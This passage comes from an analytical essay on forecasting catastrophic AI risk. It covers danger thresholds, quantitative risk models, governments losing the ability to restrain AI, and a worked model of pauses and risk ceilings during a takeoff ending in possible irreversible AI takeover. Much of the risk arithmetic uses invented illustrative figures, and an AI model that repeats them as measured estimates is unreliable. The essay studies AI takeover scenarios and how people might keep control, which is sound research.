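A list shows where harm becomes possible, but not how likely it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that capability-based thresholds often leave out external factors such as the number and type of attackers. Koessler and colleagues would instead have regulators or companies first decide how much risk they will accept, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and look for the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds that limit.

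*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) multiplies three quantities: how often somebody attempts an attack, how likely it is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. The second links most directly to test scores. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes researchers showing cybersecurity experts the tasks an AI model can solve, then asking how likely attackers with that model would be to complete a given step of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack.

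Suppose terrorists attempt 20 attacks a year, each successful attack does $100 billion of damage, and society accepts at most $10 billion of expected damage a year. The highest acceptable success rate is then 0.5 percent. If experts estimate a success rate of 0.2 percent with AI at level 20 and 0.8 percent at level 30, and the rate grows by the same factor with each level, it reaches 0.5 percent at about level 27, which is the danger level. If the number of attempts doubles, the acceptable success rate halves and the danger level falls by 5 points, even though the AI is the same.

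The choice of limit matters even more. According to Koessler and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. If the rate in the example kept rising fourfold every 10 points, tightening the limit a hundredfold, from the first figure to the second, would lower the danger level by 33 points.

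The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

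Koessler and colleagues recommend an absolute limit on the risk that AI adds. Here AI adds 0.95 percentage points a year without the safeguards and 0.1 with them. If the limit were 0.5 points, the same ability would be past the danger level without the safeguards but short of it with them.

The method's estimates are only as reliable as its inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* considers a model that can complete a simulated attack on a company network. It calculates that keeping the added damage below $1 billion a year would require reducing the model's exposure to misuse by about 98.5 percent from its level under public access. But most of the paper's inputs are its own assumptions, and it presents the figure as a target for auditors to check.

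### The point after which governments can't stop

A third definition concerns control. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks when governments would become unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Barnett, who works at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has in mind a treaty that would ban large training runs, gather AI chips in monitored data centres and let countries verify one another's compliance.

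Such a treaty is feasible because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. Running the finished model takes only a few chips. Once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to watch small clusters too, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem, since nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

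Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help build a model that could, or be modified to do either. On this definition, AI can reach the danger level before any warning shot. For example, a company might train an AI that can automate AI research and use it only internally. Nobody would be harmed, and the public might not know the model exists, but restraint would already have become much harder.

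The paper lists 15 ways to lose the option of restraint and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. One of the five is progress in algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A tenfold fall would take about two years at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest. Other routes, such as the spread of chips to places where governments can't track them, depend more on how much time passes than on AI's abilities. For these, a forecaster has to estimate a date and then use the pace of progress to convert it to a capability level.

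Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return and that governments may recognise one only after passing it, and treats this as a reason to act early. The paper's danger level is also unusually strict, because it is based on the assumption that governments want high assurance that nobody is cheating. A government content to slow down most developers could keep the option of doing so for longer.

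The main difficulty is perhaps deciding how broadly to read "substantially help." Barnett treats existing systems as below the danger threshold. But METR's finding that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic makes it harder to explain why today's best models shouldn't count. If they do count, we have already passed the threshold, and a forecaster who uses this definition can no longer assign a positive gap between any future trigger and the start of danger.

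### How the definition moves the gap

The law in the earlier table takes effect at level 31 on average. This example assumes that its trigger level has a standard deviation of 8, the danger level has a standard deviation of 9, and the two are independent. If the delay is known, the gap between the danger level and the level at which the law takes effect has a standard deviation of about 12. The danger levels below are invented, and each estimate uses the earlier risks of 5 percent for a timely response and 60 percent for a late one.

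| What counts as danger | Danger level | Gap | Chance of a late response | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ability on a list | 25 | −6 | 69% | 43% |
| Modelled risk above a limit | 40 | +9 | 23% | 17% |
| Governments can no longer restrain AI | 28 | −3 | 60% | 38% |

The forecaster's beliefs about AI and politics are the same in every row, so the estimates shouldn't differ this much. They differ because the table keeps the two risks fixed while the meaning of "late" changes. Passing a listed ability without binding caution may carry much less than a 60 percent risk. If the forecaster thinks the risk is 20 percent, the estimate in the top row falls from 43 to 15 percent. Anyone who borrows a danger level from a source therefore has to estimate the risk after passing that particular level.

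Governments could lose control before the first disaster. A forecaster who uses the middle row counts a law that starts at level 31 as timely, because it takes effect nine points before the modelled danger. But if governments lost the ability to enforce such a law at level 28, it would start too late, even though no disaster had happened yet, and the 5 percent risk for timely caution would be far too low.

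Caution has to begin by whichever of the two levels comes first. When both levels are uncertain, the earlier one averages lower than either level does on its own. If they follow independent normal distributions, each with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, the earlier one averages 34.4. A forecaster who considers only one level would then overstate the gap by more than 5 points on average.

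### When danger builds up gradually

All three definitions set a specific level at which danger begins, but danger may instead grow gradually, with more capable AI posing a higher monthly risk. A forecaster can still use the two-level calculation by treating this gradual risk as uncertainty about where the danger level lies.

Suppose AI follows a fixed path, so that each capability level corresponds to a date. If *H*(*x*) is the cumulative hazard by level *x* without caution, the earlier formula gives the chance that danger has already struck:

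$$\Pr(D \le x) = 1 - e^{-H(x)}$$

This curve can represent an uncertain danger level *D*, the AI level at which catastrophe would strike, just as a response function can represent an uncertain trigger level. In the following example, AI gains 14 points a year and the hazards are invented.

| Capability levels | Monthly hazard | *H* by the end | Chance that danger has struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 6% |
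| 14 to 28 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 26% |
| 28 to 42 | 0.06 | 1.02 | 64% |

The median danger level is about 36. If caution takes effect at level 28, there is a 26 percent chance that it is late. Late now means the catastrophe has already happened, so the 60 percent in the earlier formula becomes 100. Timely caution still leaves a 5 percent risk, which brings the headline estimate to 30 percent. Delaying caution by one point raises the estimate to about 33 percent, so the change is gradual.

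A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard should average the resulting probabilities of catastrophe rather than the hazards. If *H* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the chance of catastrophe is the average of 9.5 and 59.3 percent, or 34 percent. Putting the average hazard of 0.5 into the formula gives 39 percent, which is too high.

The conversion holds only for one path. Suppose the trigger is at level 14 and caution takes a year to start. At the original speed, AI reaches level 28 by then, and caution is late 26 percent of the time. At double speed, AI spends half as long at each level but reaches level 42 before caution starts, and caution is late 40 percent of the time.

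The same curve fits both ways of thinking about danger as long as AI keeps improving on schedule, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether a pause is enough. If danger begins at a fixed but unknown level, and AI has reached level 28 without a catastrophe, then staying at 28 is safe. If danger is a hazard of 0.02 a month, staying there for a year without other precautions carries a 21 percent risk of catastrophe.

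### From crossing a threshold to an extreme loss

So far the calculation has assigned the same risk to every late response. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to link threshold crossings to the size of the loss using catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change suddenly when conditions change slightly.

In Perrier's model, a single quantity $\alpha$ controls the AI system. It might be training compute, or how independently the system acts. Below a critical value $\alpha_c$ the system rests in a safe state and the loss *Y* is zero. Above it the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one. Since $\alpha$ varies randomly, it may cross the line by chance. The theorem states that for a large loss *y*,

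$$\Pr(Y > y) = \Pr(\alpha \ge \alpha_c + \eta(y))$$

where $\eta(y)$ is how far past the threshold $\alpha$ must go to cause a loss of *y*. The theorem assumes that $\eta(y)$ shrinks to zero as *y* grows. The chance of an extreme loss then becomes almost the same as the chance of crossing at all, and anyone who keeps $\alpha$ away from the threshold has also limited the extreme losses.

That assumption is strong, because it makes the smallest crossing cause the largest loss. Perrier's main example doesn't satisfy it. In that example, the harmful state grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so larger losses need larger crossings and $\eta(y)$ grows with *y*. If $\alpha$ follows a bell curve and the threshold is one standard deviation above its average, the chance of crossing is 16 percent. If an extreme loss requires going two standard deviations further, its chance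 is 0.13 percent, more than a hundred times smaller.

The chance of crossing the threshold is still an upper limit on the chance of an extreme loss, provided that a single quantity controls the danger and no loss is possible below the threshold. Perrier uses no data from real AI systems to test either assumption. Nothing in the model justifies raising the 60 percent estimate of risk after a late response towards 100 percent.

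### What capability tests miss

A forecaster also has to know how close today's AI is to the danger level, and tests measure this imperfectly. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) explains that a developer's test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because it measures only what the model achieved with that developer's prompts, tools and computing budget. Somebody else may get more from the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, observed that models which fail without tools often succeed with them.

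Test results depend a good deal on how many tokens (small pieces of text) a model is allowed to process. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59 percent on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that AISI used in April, with no sign of levelling off. A model that looks safe under a small limit might complete the attack under a larger one.

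Small samples add to the problem. The same paper lists two models that failed all ten attempts at the network and reports their success rates as below 5 percent. But a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time would fail ten times in a row about 11 percent of the time, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate after ten failures extends to 31 percent.

Tests can also overstate ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a task precise enough to become a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on, while real work is messier. It recommends giving models a few long, realistic tasks and letting people help them past incidental obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs, to find the most AI can achieve. This maximum matters more than the average when estimating where danger begins, because an attacker may need to succeed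 only once.

The risk from AI acting on its own depends on what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the two and observes that showing a system can do something gives little indication of when it will try. The paper also cautions that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a hidden danger exists.

Systematic error distorts a forecast more than random error does. For example, the law with a gap of 9 and a spread of 12 might use a fixed test score as its trigger. If tests understate ability by 5 points, AI is 5 points more capable than expected when the trigger fires, so the gap shrinks to 4 and the estimate rises from 17 to 25 percent. Adding a random testing error of 5 points as well widens the spread to 13 and raises the estimate by less than one further point.

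Abilities differ even within one domain. In tests by the security company Irregular, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 percent of the challenges labelled hard, but only 30 percent of the medium ones and none of the "Elite" ones. According to an analysis cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning software flaws into attacks, which is about 8 points at the usual pace. Its lead at finding flaws was less clear. When danger begins depends on the slower ability if an attack needs both, and on the faster one if either is enough.

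In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) argues that capability tests would need complete lists of dangerous scenarios and abilities, which nobody has. Miotti therefore defines a "danger threshold" by training compute, above which a regulator must oversee development, and a higher "moratorium threshold", above which only an international consortium may build AI. The danger threshold is easy to check, but as with any compute threshold, the level of capability it corresponds to rises as algorithms improve.

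### Asking experts for a range

Forecasters have no AI catastrophes to count, so they have to ask experts. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* collected 11 reviewers' low, middle and high estimates of yearly deaths, and the same approach works for estimating the level at which danger begins.

1. Fix the question. State which catastrophe counts, which definition of danger applies, who can use the AI and what defences are in place.
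2. Ask for a low value, with a 5 percent chance that danger begins below it, and a high value, with a 5 percent chance that it begins above. Then ask for the middle value, with even chances on each side. Asking for the middle first tends to pull the other two towards it.
3. Ask what would change each value. An expert might lower all three if a test with a larger budget succeeded, or raise them if every DNA supplier screened its orders. If one unresolved question accounts for most of the range, ask for a separate range under each answer.
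4. Ask where the trigger would be if danger turned out to begin at the low value, and again at the high value. The answers show whether the two levels move together.

The expert should see recent test results before answering, because someone who underestimates today's models will estimate that danger begins too many points above them. In the Forecasting Research Institute study, most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

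Suppose an expert answers 15, 35 and 65 points above today's best model. A common rule weights the outer values at 0.185 each and the middle one at 0.63, which yields an average of about 37 and a standard deviation of about 15. The bell-curve formula gives a reasonable first answer, but a simulation would be more accurate because the range is lopsided.

The expert also expects the law's trigger at level 10, give or take 8, and thinks it would move down by 4 points if danger began 20 points earlier than expected. On bell curves, the trigger moves by $\rho\sigma_T/\sigma_D$ points for each point of danger, so

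$$\rho = \frac{4}{20} \times \frac{15}{8} = 0.375$$

With 21 points of progress during the delay, the gap is 37 − 10 − 21 = 6. The correlation narrows the spread from 17 to 14 and lowers the headline estimate from 25 to 23 percent. If the expert's three answers had each been 10 points lower, the estimate would have been 39 percent.

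## A worked case: stopping at different points in an 18-month takeoff

The two-level calculation assigns the same 60 percent risk to every late response, whether caution comes a week or two years after the danger level. A model of AI progress over time can instead assign a separate risk to each stopping point. The economist Li Gan builds such a model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

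*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, provides the model's main inputs. Its example runs from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding, to top-expert-dominating AI, which outdoes the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takeoff lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40 percent is roughly 1 percent per company per month, the proposals' example cap.

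The AI Futures Project offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also treats the numbers as judgments. The model can therefore show what those judgments imply, but it adds no evidence that the risk is 75 percent.

### Capability, hazard and safety knowledge

Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. At full speed, the lab gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months, however the lab uses it. Research speed rises with the square root of the computing power behind it, and the final model makes research ten times as fast as the first one did. Together, these effects raise the speed of progress 28-fold over the 18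 months.

The monthly hazard is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

Here *h*(*F*) is the monthly state hazard of a model in use. The other term in the brackets is the step hazard of advancing to a stronger model, where $\dot F$ is the speed of progress. At full speed, Gan makes the two hazards equal at every date, but a pause stops only the step hazard.

*S* is the lab's stock of safety knowledge, and it reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to the stock halves both. In the basic version of the model, knowledge never goes out of date, so what the lab learns from an early AI model also reduces the hazard from every later one. A month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

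Gan infers the 8.3 percent, which nobody has measured, from the 40 percent judgment. To do this, Gan treats the risk cap as a year's pause at the very start of takeoff, with computing power frozen and safety research continuing at its usual share. The 8.3 percent is how productive safety research would have to be for such a pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

### How the risk builds up

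A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. Gan assumes that three-quarters of this hazard comes in the upper half of the capability scale. The hazard per unit of capability then grows ninefold from one end of the scale to the other, and the hazard accumulated by level *F* is

$$H(F) = \ln 4 \times \frac{9^F - 1}{8}$$

The month in which a full-speed lab reaches that level is

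$$t(F) = 12\log_2\!\left[1 + 2.03\,(1 - 10^{-F})\right]$$

These figures, calculated from the paper's formulas, give the risk up to each point:

| Capability | Month reached | Accumulated hazard | Chance of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 15.1 | 0.35 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 17.0 | 0.73 | 52% |
| 1 | 18.0 | 1.39 | 75% |

The first 11 months add 12 percentage points of risk, and the last month adds 23. But the four quarters of the capability scale add 12, 17, 22 and 23 points, which is much more even. Risk rises so steeply near the end mainly because the lab crosses the last quarter of the scale in one month, after taking 11 months to cross the first.

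So misplacing a trigger by a tenth of the scale changes the risk by 4 to 10 points, depending on where the trigger is, while an error of a month or two in the response delay can change it by far more. Suppose the trigger is at 0.25 and works as planned. If the response takes four months, AI is about halfway up the scale and the accumulated risk is 29 percent. Two more months of delay bring it to 52 percent. Seven months after the trigger, the takeoff is over. The draft SAFE AI Act's 18-month start-up period would last as long as the whole takeoff.

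The estimate here has no single jump like the one from 5 to 60 percent, but near the end of the takeoff, a delay of a few weeks has a similar effect.

### Holding a dangerous model still

The 29 percent in the table covers only the risk incurred up to the halfway point. A lab that stops there still has the model it built, and people are presumably using it, so any risk from that continued use is additional.

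*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on pauses between rival countries, lists the fitted constants needed to calculate the hazard of holding that model. At the halfway point, a full-speed lab gains 0.093 units of capability a month, and each unit carries a hazard of 1.14, so the full-speed hazard is about 0.107 a month. Half of that is state hazard, so the halfway model carries about 0.053 a month even if the lab never trains another.

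If safety research makes no progress, holding the model for a year adds a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.053 = 0.64, a 47 percent risk of catastrophe during the year. At the usual rate of safety progress, the hazard falls by 8.3 percent each month, so the year carries only as much hazard as 7.5 months at the starting rate. The risk is then 33 percent. The same calculation for other stopping points gives:

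| Capability held | Hazard a month at the start | Risk over a year, no safety progress | Risk over a year, usual safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 3% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.014 | 15% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 47% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 0.183 | 89% | 75% |

These risks all assume that no catastrophe happened before the stopping point. With the earlier risk included, stopping halfway and waiting a year carries a total risk of 63 percent without safety progress and 52 percent with it. After about 19 and a half months of waiting without safety progress, the total exceeds the 75 percent risk of not stopping at all.

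That comparison favors the lab that never stops, because the model assumes all danger ends when AI reaches level 1. Gan assumes this because a top-expert-dominating AI still under human control might help align its successors. If the final model's state hazard instead continued, falling only at the usual rate of safety research, it would add another 6.9 to the cumulative hazard and make catastrophe almost certain. Gan also tests versions in which danger continues after the takeoff, but rescales the hazards so that the full-speed total stays at 75 percent.

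The state hazards also depend on the assumed speed of takeoff. Gan starts with the total risk and the time spent at each level, then chooses state hazards to fit. If the lab passes through a level quickly, the monthly hazard there has to be higher to produce the same total. With a nine-month takeoff and the same 75 percent risk, the halfway model's hazard would be 0.09 a month instead of 0.053, even with no new evidence about the model itself.

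### When a pause stops paying

A pause does most of its good after it ends, by giving the lab more safety knowledge for the rest of the climb. Gan expresses the value of a month's pause as the cumulative hazard it saves:

$$v = qA - w$$

*A* is the hazard still ahead, *q* is the safety knowledge gained per month of pause, and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of takeoff, with the usual safety research, a month of pause lowers the total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Further up the scale, *w* grows and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Eventually the value turns negative, and after that a pause raises the total risk.

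When that happens depends on what the lab does with its computing power. The table also gives the total risk, calculated from Gan's formulas, if the lab pauses for a year and then continues on its old schedule.

| Computing power during the pause | Value turns negative | Total risk, pause at the start | Total risk, pause halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | month 14.8 | 57% | 77% |
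| Usual safety share | month 15.9 | 40% | 67% |
| Research share moves to safety | month 16.7 | 15% | 51% |

A lab that pauses halfway and gives all its computing power to customers does slightly worse than one that never pauses. It still learns from watching its deployed models, at half the usual rate, but not enough to make up for the year of exposure. If the lab instead moves the research share of its computing power to safety, the same year at the same level cuts the risk by 24 points. To estimate the risk, a forecaster therefore has to predict how the lab will use its computing power during a pause, as well as whether it will pause.

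The risk also depends on how fast the lab moves after the pause. Its computing power has quadrupled during the year, so it could get through the later levels faster than before. In Gan's simulation of a pause near the start, a lab that resumes research at its full share ends with a 20 percent risk. A lab that keeps to the old schedule ends with a 15 percent risk, because it has more time to learn before it reaches the dangerous models.

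But if safety research achieves nothing, moving through those levels quickly helps. In that case, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the early model is fairly harmless and the lab later spends less time with the dangerous ones. Starting the same pause after month 12.8 raises the risk.

### Early or late

The basic model strongly favours pausing at the start. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down matters most late in the takeoff, when going too quickly is riskier and smarter AI systems can help with safety research.

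Two changes to the model bring it closer to that view. In one, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, but the best start for a year's pause is still month 0. In the other, half of the lab's safety knowledge becomes useless over the full climb, because methods that work on early models don't work on later ones. That moves the best start only to month 2.1, and waiting until then gains a negligible 0.03 points.

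With both changes, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent risk of catastrophe. Pausing immediately leaves a 30 percent risk, and pausing at month 13.5 leaves about 32 percent. The choice between an early and a fairly late pause therefore affects the total risk much less than one might expect from the debate. It matters a good deal more if a regulator has also promised to keep the risk low in every month.

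### A ceiling can leave only a narrow window

The monthly cap in the AI Futures Project's example is a *risk ceiling*, a limit on the hazard at any one time. Gan sets it at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, about 1.6 percent each. A full-speed lab exceeds this ceiling from month 13.1, and its hazard is 1.20 a month by the end.

A second promise is that no capability level will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12 months represent the United States' lead over China. The AI Futures Project thinks China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. The catch-up time may shrink during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a pause that both countries observe while their computing power keeps growing. If the follower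 secretly broke the agreement two years into the pause, it would catch up in under six months.

The next table uses the version of the model in which safety research becomes more productive and old knowledge fades. The lab pauses for 12 months, moves its research computing power to safety, and then returns to its old schedule and usual safety share.

| Ceiling, hazard a month | Pause needed if it starts at once | Starts at which a 12-month pause works |
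|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | 35.5 months | none |
| 0.15 | 23.5 months | months 13.5 to 15.8 |
| 0.30 | 16.0 months | months 8.5 to 16.7 |
| 0.50 | 10.5 months | months 0 to 17.2 |

At a ceiling of 0.15, the window is little more than two months wide. If a lab pauses before month 13.5, it learns from models that are too weak, and too much of what it learned has faded by the time it reaches the final models. If it waits beyond month 15.8, it has exceeded the ceiling, and no later pause can undo that.

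The ceiling therefore rules out starting at month 9.2, which would minimise the total risk. The best permitted start is month 13.5, which leaves the total risk almost 5 points higher. A regulator who enforced this ceiling would lower the peak but raise the overall chance of catastrophe.

With a ceiling of 0.0492, no start time for the pause works. Even if productivity stays constant and knowledge lasts, as the basic version assumes, an immediate pause of this kind would have to last 17.2 months, five months longer than the deadline allows. A lab that wants to keep this ceiling has to keep doing much more safety research after the pause ends.

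### The second sharp boundary

Whether any rule can guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline depends on how productive safety research is. On the scale used here, 1 is the productivity behind the 8.3 percent figure, and 0.5 means the same work yields half as much knowledge. No rule can guarantee both if productivity is below 0.57, but at least one can if it is above 0.69.

The 0.57 comes from a short calculation:

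1. With no safety knowledge at all, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings.
2. Putting all computing power into safety research multiplies learning by only 2.74, because returns diminish. At a productivity of 1, each halving then takes 2.9 months, and all of them together take 17.2.
3. The deadline allows 30 months in total, 18 for the takeoff and 12 of delay. The lab runs out of time if productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57.

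This test is generous because it assumes the lab can use every chip for safety work for all 30 months and still reach level 1. A plan that fails it would still fail if the lab reordered the work or paused at a better time.

In Gan's *learn-then-replay* plan for the upper boundary, the lab stays at level 0 for a year and puts everything into safety research. It then follows the original full-speed schedule, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so matching the old pace takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. At a productivity of 0.69 or more, the hazard stays below the ceiling throughout.

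The plan needs productivity above 0.57 mainly because an advancing lab also has step hazard, which doubles the final hazard and requires another halving. Nobody has shown whether another plan could work at a productivity between 0.57 and 0.69.

Customers get nothing for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator can be sure that productivity is at least 1, the plan of this type with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of learning at the start, and customers lose 4.1 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore greatly reduce the loss from keeping the promise.

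Unlike at the knife edge between a trigger and a danger level, risk changes smoothly across this boundary, though a regulator's ability to honestly make a promise changes abruptly. By Gan's formulas, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69 and about 15 percent at 0.57. At 0.57, the hazard peaks at 0.11 a month, more than twice the ceiling, but only at the very end. A forecaster shouldn't jump from a low estimate to a high one merely because productivity has fallen below the boundary.

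Keeping the ceiling doesn't guarantee a low risk either. A hazard of 0.0492 every month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan also simulates a simple way of enforcing the ceiling, in which the lab slows down whenever it would otherwise exceed the limit. At half the fitted productivity, this takes 25 months of delay and raises the total risk from 75 to about 82 percent. The lab never exceeds the permitted hazard, but it spends so long close to it that the total comes out worse. (That comparison rescales the hazards to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent. Without the rescaling, full speed carries a 94 percent risk and the ceiling lowers it to 88.)

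Much also depends on how Gan turned the 40 percent judgment into a productivity. If the year's pause behind that figure had moved research computing power into safety, instead of leaving safety at its usual share, the same 40 percent would imply a productivity of only 0.46. With the hazards refitted and the ceiling kept at 0.0492, the fastest possible learning would then take 29.5 of the 30 months, and learn-then-replay would fail. The AI Futures Project's example doesn't settle which kind of pause is closer to what the project had in mind, so it can't show which side of the boundary we are on.

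### If the full-speed risk is much lower

Many forecasters would reject the 75 percent estimate. Gan cites a 25 percent estimate of AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The companion paper on agreements uses 75 percent as the upper end of a range and 25 percent as its lower estimate.

Lowering the full-speed risk reduces the hazard at every level by the same proportion. The figures below are calculated from the formulas, except for the matching ceilings, which Gan reports.

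| Full-speed risk | Risk by the halfway point | Added in the last month | Holding the halfway model for a year, no safety progress | Matching ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 29% | 23 points | 47% | 0.0492 |
| 25% | 7% | 11 points | 12% | 0.0102 |
| 10% | 3% | 5 points | 5% | 0.0037 |
| 5% | 1% | 2 points | 2% | 0.0018 |

The last month contributes under a third of the total risk in the 75 percent case. In the other cases, it adds fewer percentage points but accounts for almost half of the total.

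The boundaries stay at 0.57 and 0.69 because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the hazard. Without protection, the final model is still 57 times too dangerous, so the lab still needs 5.8 halvings. The times at which a pause turns harmful also stay the same, because the hazard ahead shrinks along with the hazard of standing still.

A regulator might well keep the ceiling at 0.0492 whatever the overall risk, which would make the promise much easier to keep. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the formulas put the two boundaries at about 0.35 and 0.46. At 5 percent, a full-speed lab with the fitted productivity never reaches the ceiling. The sharp boundary therefore matters mainly to regulators who demand a large reduction in risk, whatever level they start from.

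### What depends on the steep final months

Gan's curve is steep for two reasons. Progress accelerates, and each unit of capability is more dangerous than the last. To see how much each contributes, we can keep the 75 percent total and the capability path but spread the hazard differently:

| How the hazard is spread | By month 11 | By month 15.1 | By month 17 | Last month adds | A pause stops paying |
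|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's assumption | 12% | 29% | 52% | 23 points | month 15.9 |
| Evenly over capability | 29% | 50% | 65% | 10 points | month 14.9 |
| Evenly over time | 57% | 69% | 73% | 2 points | month 12.2 |

The final column assumes the usual safety share and equal amounts of state and step hazard.

The 23 points depend heavily on the assumption that danger is concentrated near the end. If the hazard is the same every month, a lab that stops at month 17 has already run nearly all the risk, so stopping then avoids very little of it. Anyone who uses this model to argue that a last-minute stop could still save us is assuming that the hazard rises steeply near the end.

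The advice to pause early doesn't depend on the curve being steep. A pause is worthwhile while plenty of hazard remains ahead, and it stops being worthwhile near the end in all three cases. If anything, a flatter curve makes the deadline for a useful pause earlier. The need for time to learn doesn't depend on a steep curve either, though the exact boundary at 0.57 would change with the hazard of the final model.

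The overall pattern is broadly similar for longer and shorter takeoffs. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, the final month still adds about 18 points, and the two productivity boundaries fall to 0.50 and 0.59. If it lasts nine months, the final month adds 33 points.

A shorter takeoff deserves some weight. The forecasts for this stretch that Gan consulted in October 2026 had medians of 9 to 18 months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts, mainly because of METR's findings at Anthropic. They now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The 18-month example predates that update by three months. Anyone who reuses it should probably rerun the calculation with a shorter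 takeoff, because the same response delay would then take up a larger share of it.

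## Checking and reporting a headline estimate

Gan states the 75 percent judgment behind the takeoff model, but many forecasters publish a headline estimate that depends on whether caution or danger comes first without saying which they expect. Readers have to find that assumption before they can check the estimate.

### Finding the assumed order

The assumption is often part of a single conditional probability, such as the 40 percent in Carlsmith's fifth step, the chance that power-seeking AI goes on to disempower nearly everyone. Suppose a forecaster thinks this chance is 10 percent if governments impose binding precautions in time and 70 percent if they don't. An estimate of 40 percent then implies an even chance that governments act in time. Another forecaster might think the chance is 40 percent whatever governments do. Both report 40 percent, but only the first should revise it when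 a legislature passes a strict law.

If the forecaster hasn't explained the headline number, a reader can work out the gap it implies. With the earlier illustrative risks of 5 percent for a timely response and 60 percent for a late one, the chance of a late response is the headline minus 5, divided by 55. A headline of 10 percent therefore implies a 9 percent chance of being late, which on a bell curve means a gap of about 1.3 spreads. If the spread is 12 index points, as in the earlier law example, the gap has to be about 16 points, which is more than a year of progress at 14 points a year. A forecaster who publishes that 10 percent should be able to say who will act that early.

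The dates forecasters give sometimes show whether they expect restrictions before harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75 percent chance by 2034. The median chance of a major AI-driven harm, meaning at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, was 62 percent by 2050. If such an event happened, experts thought it as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31 percent by that year. The typical expert therefore seems to expect a first restriction well before the first major harm.

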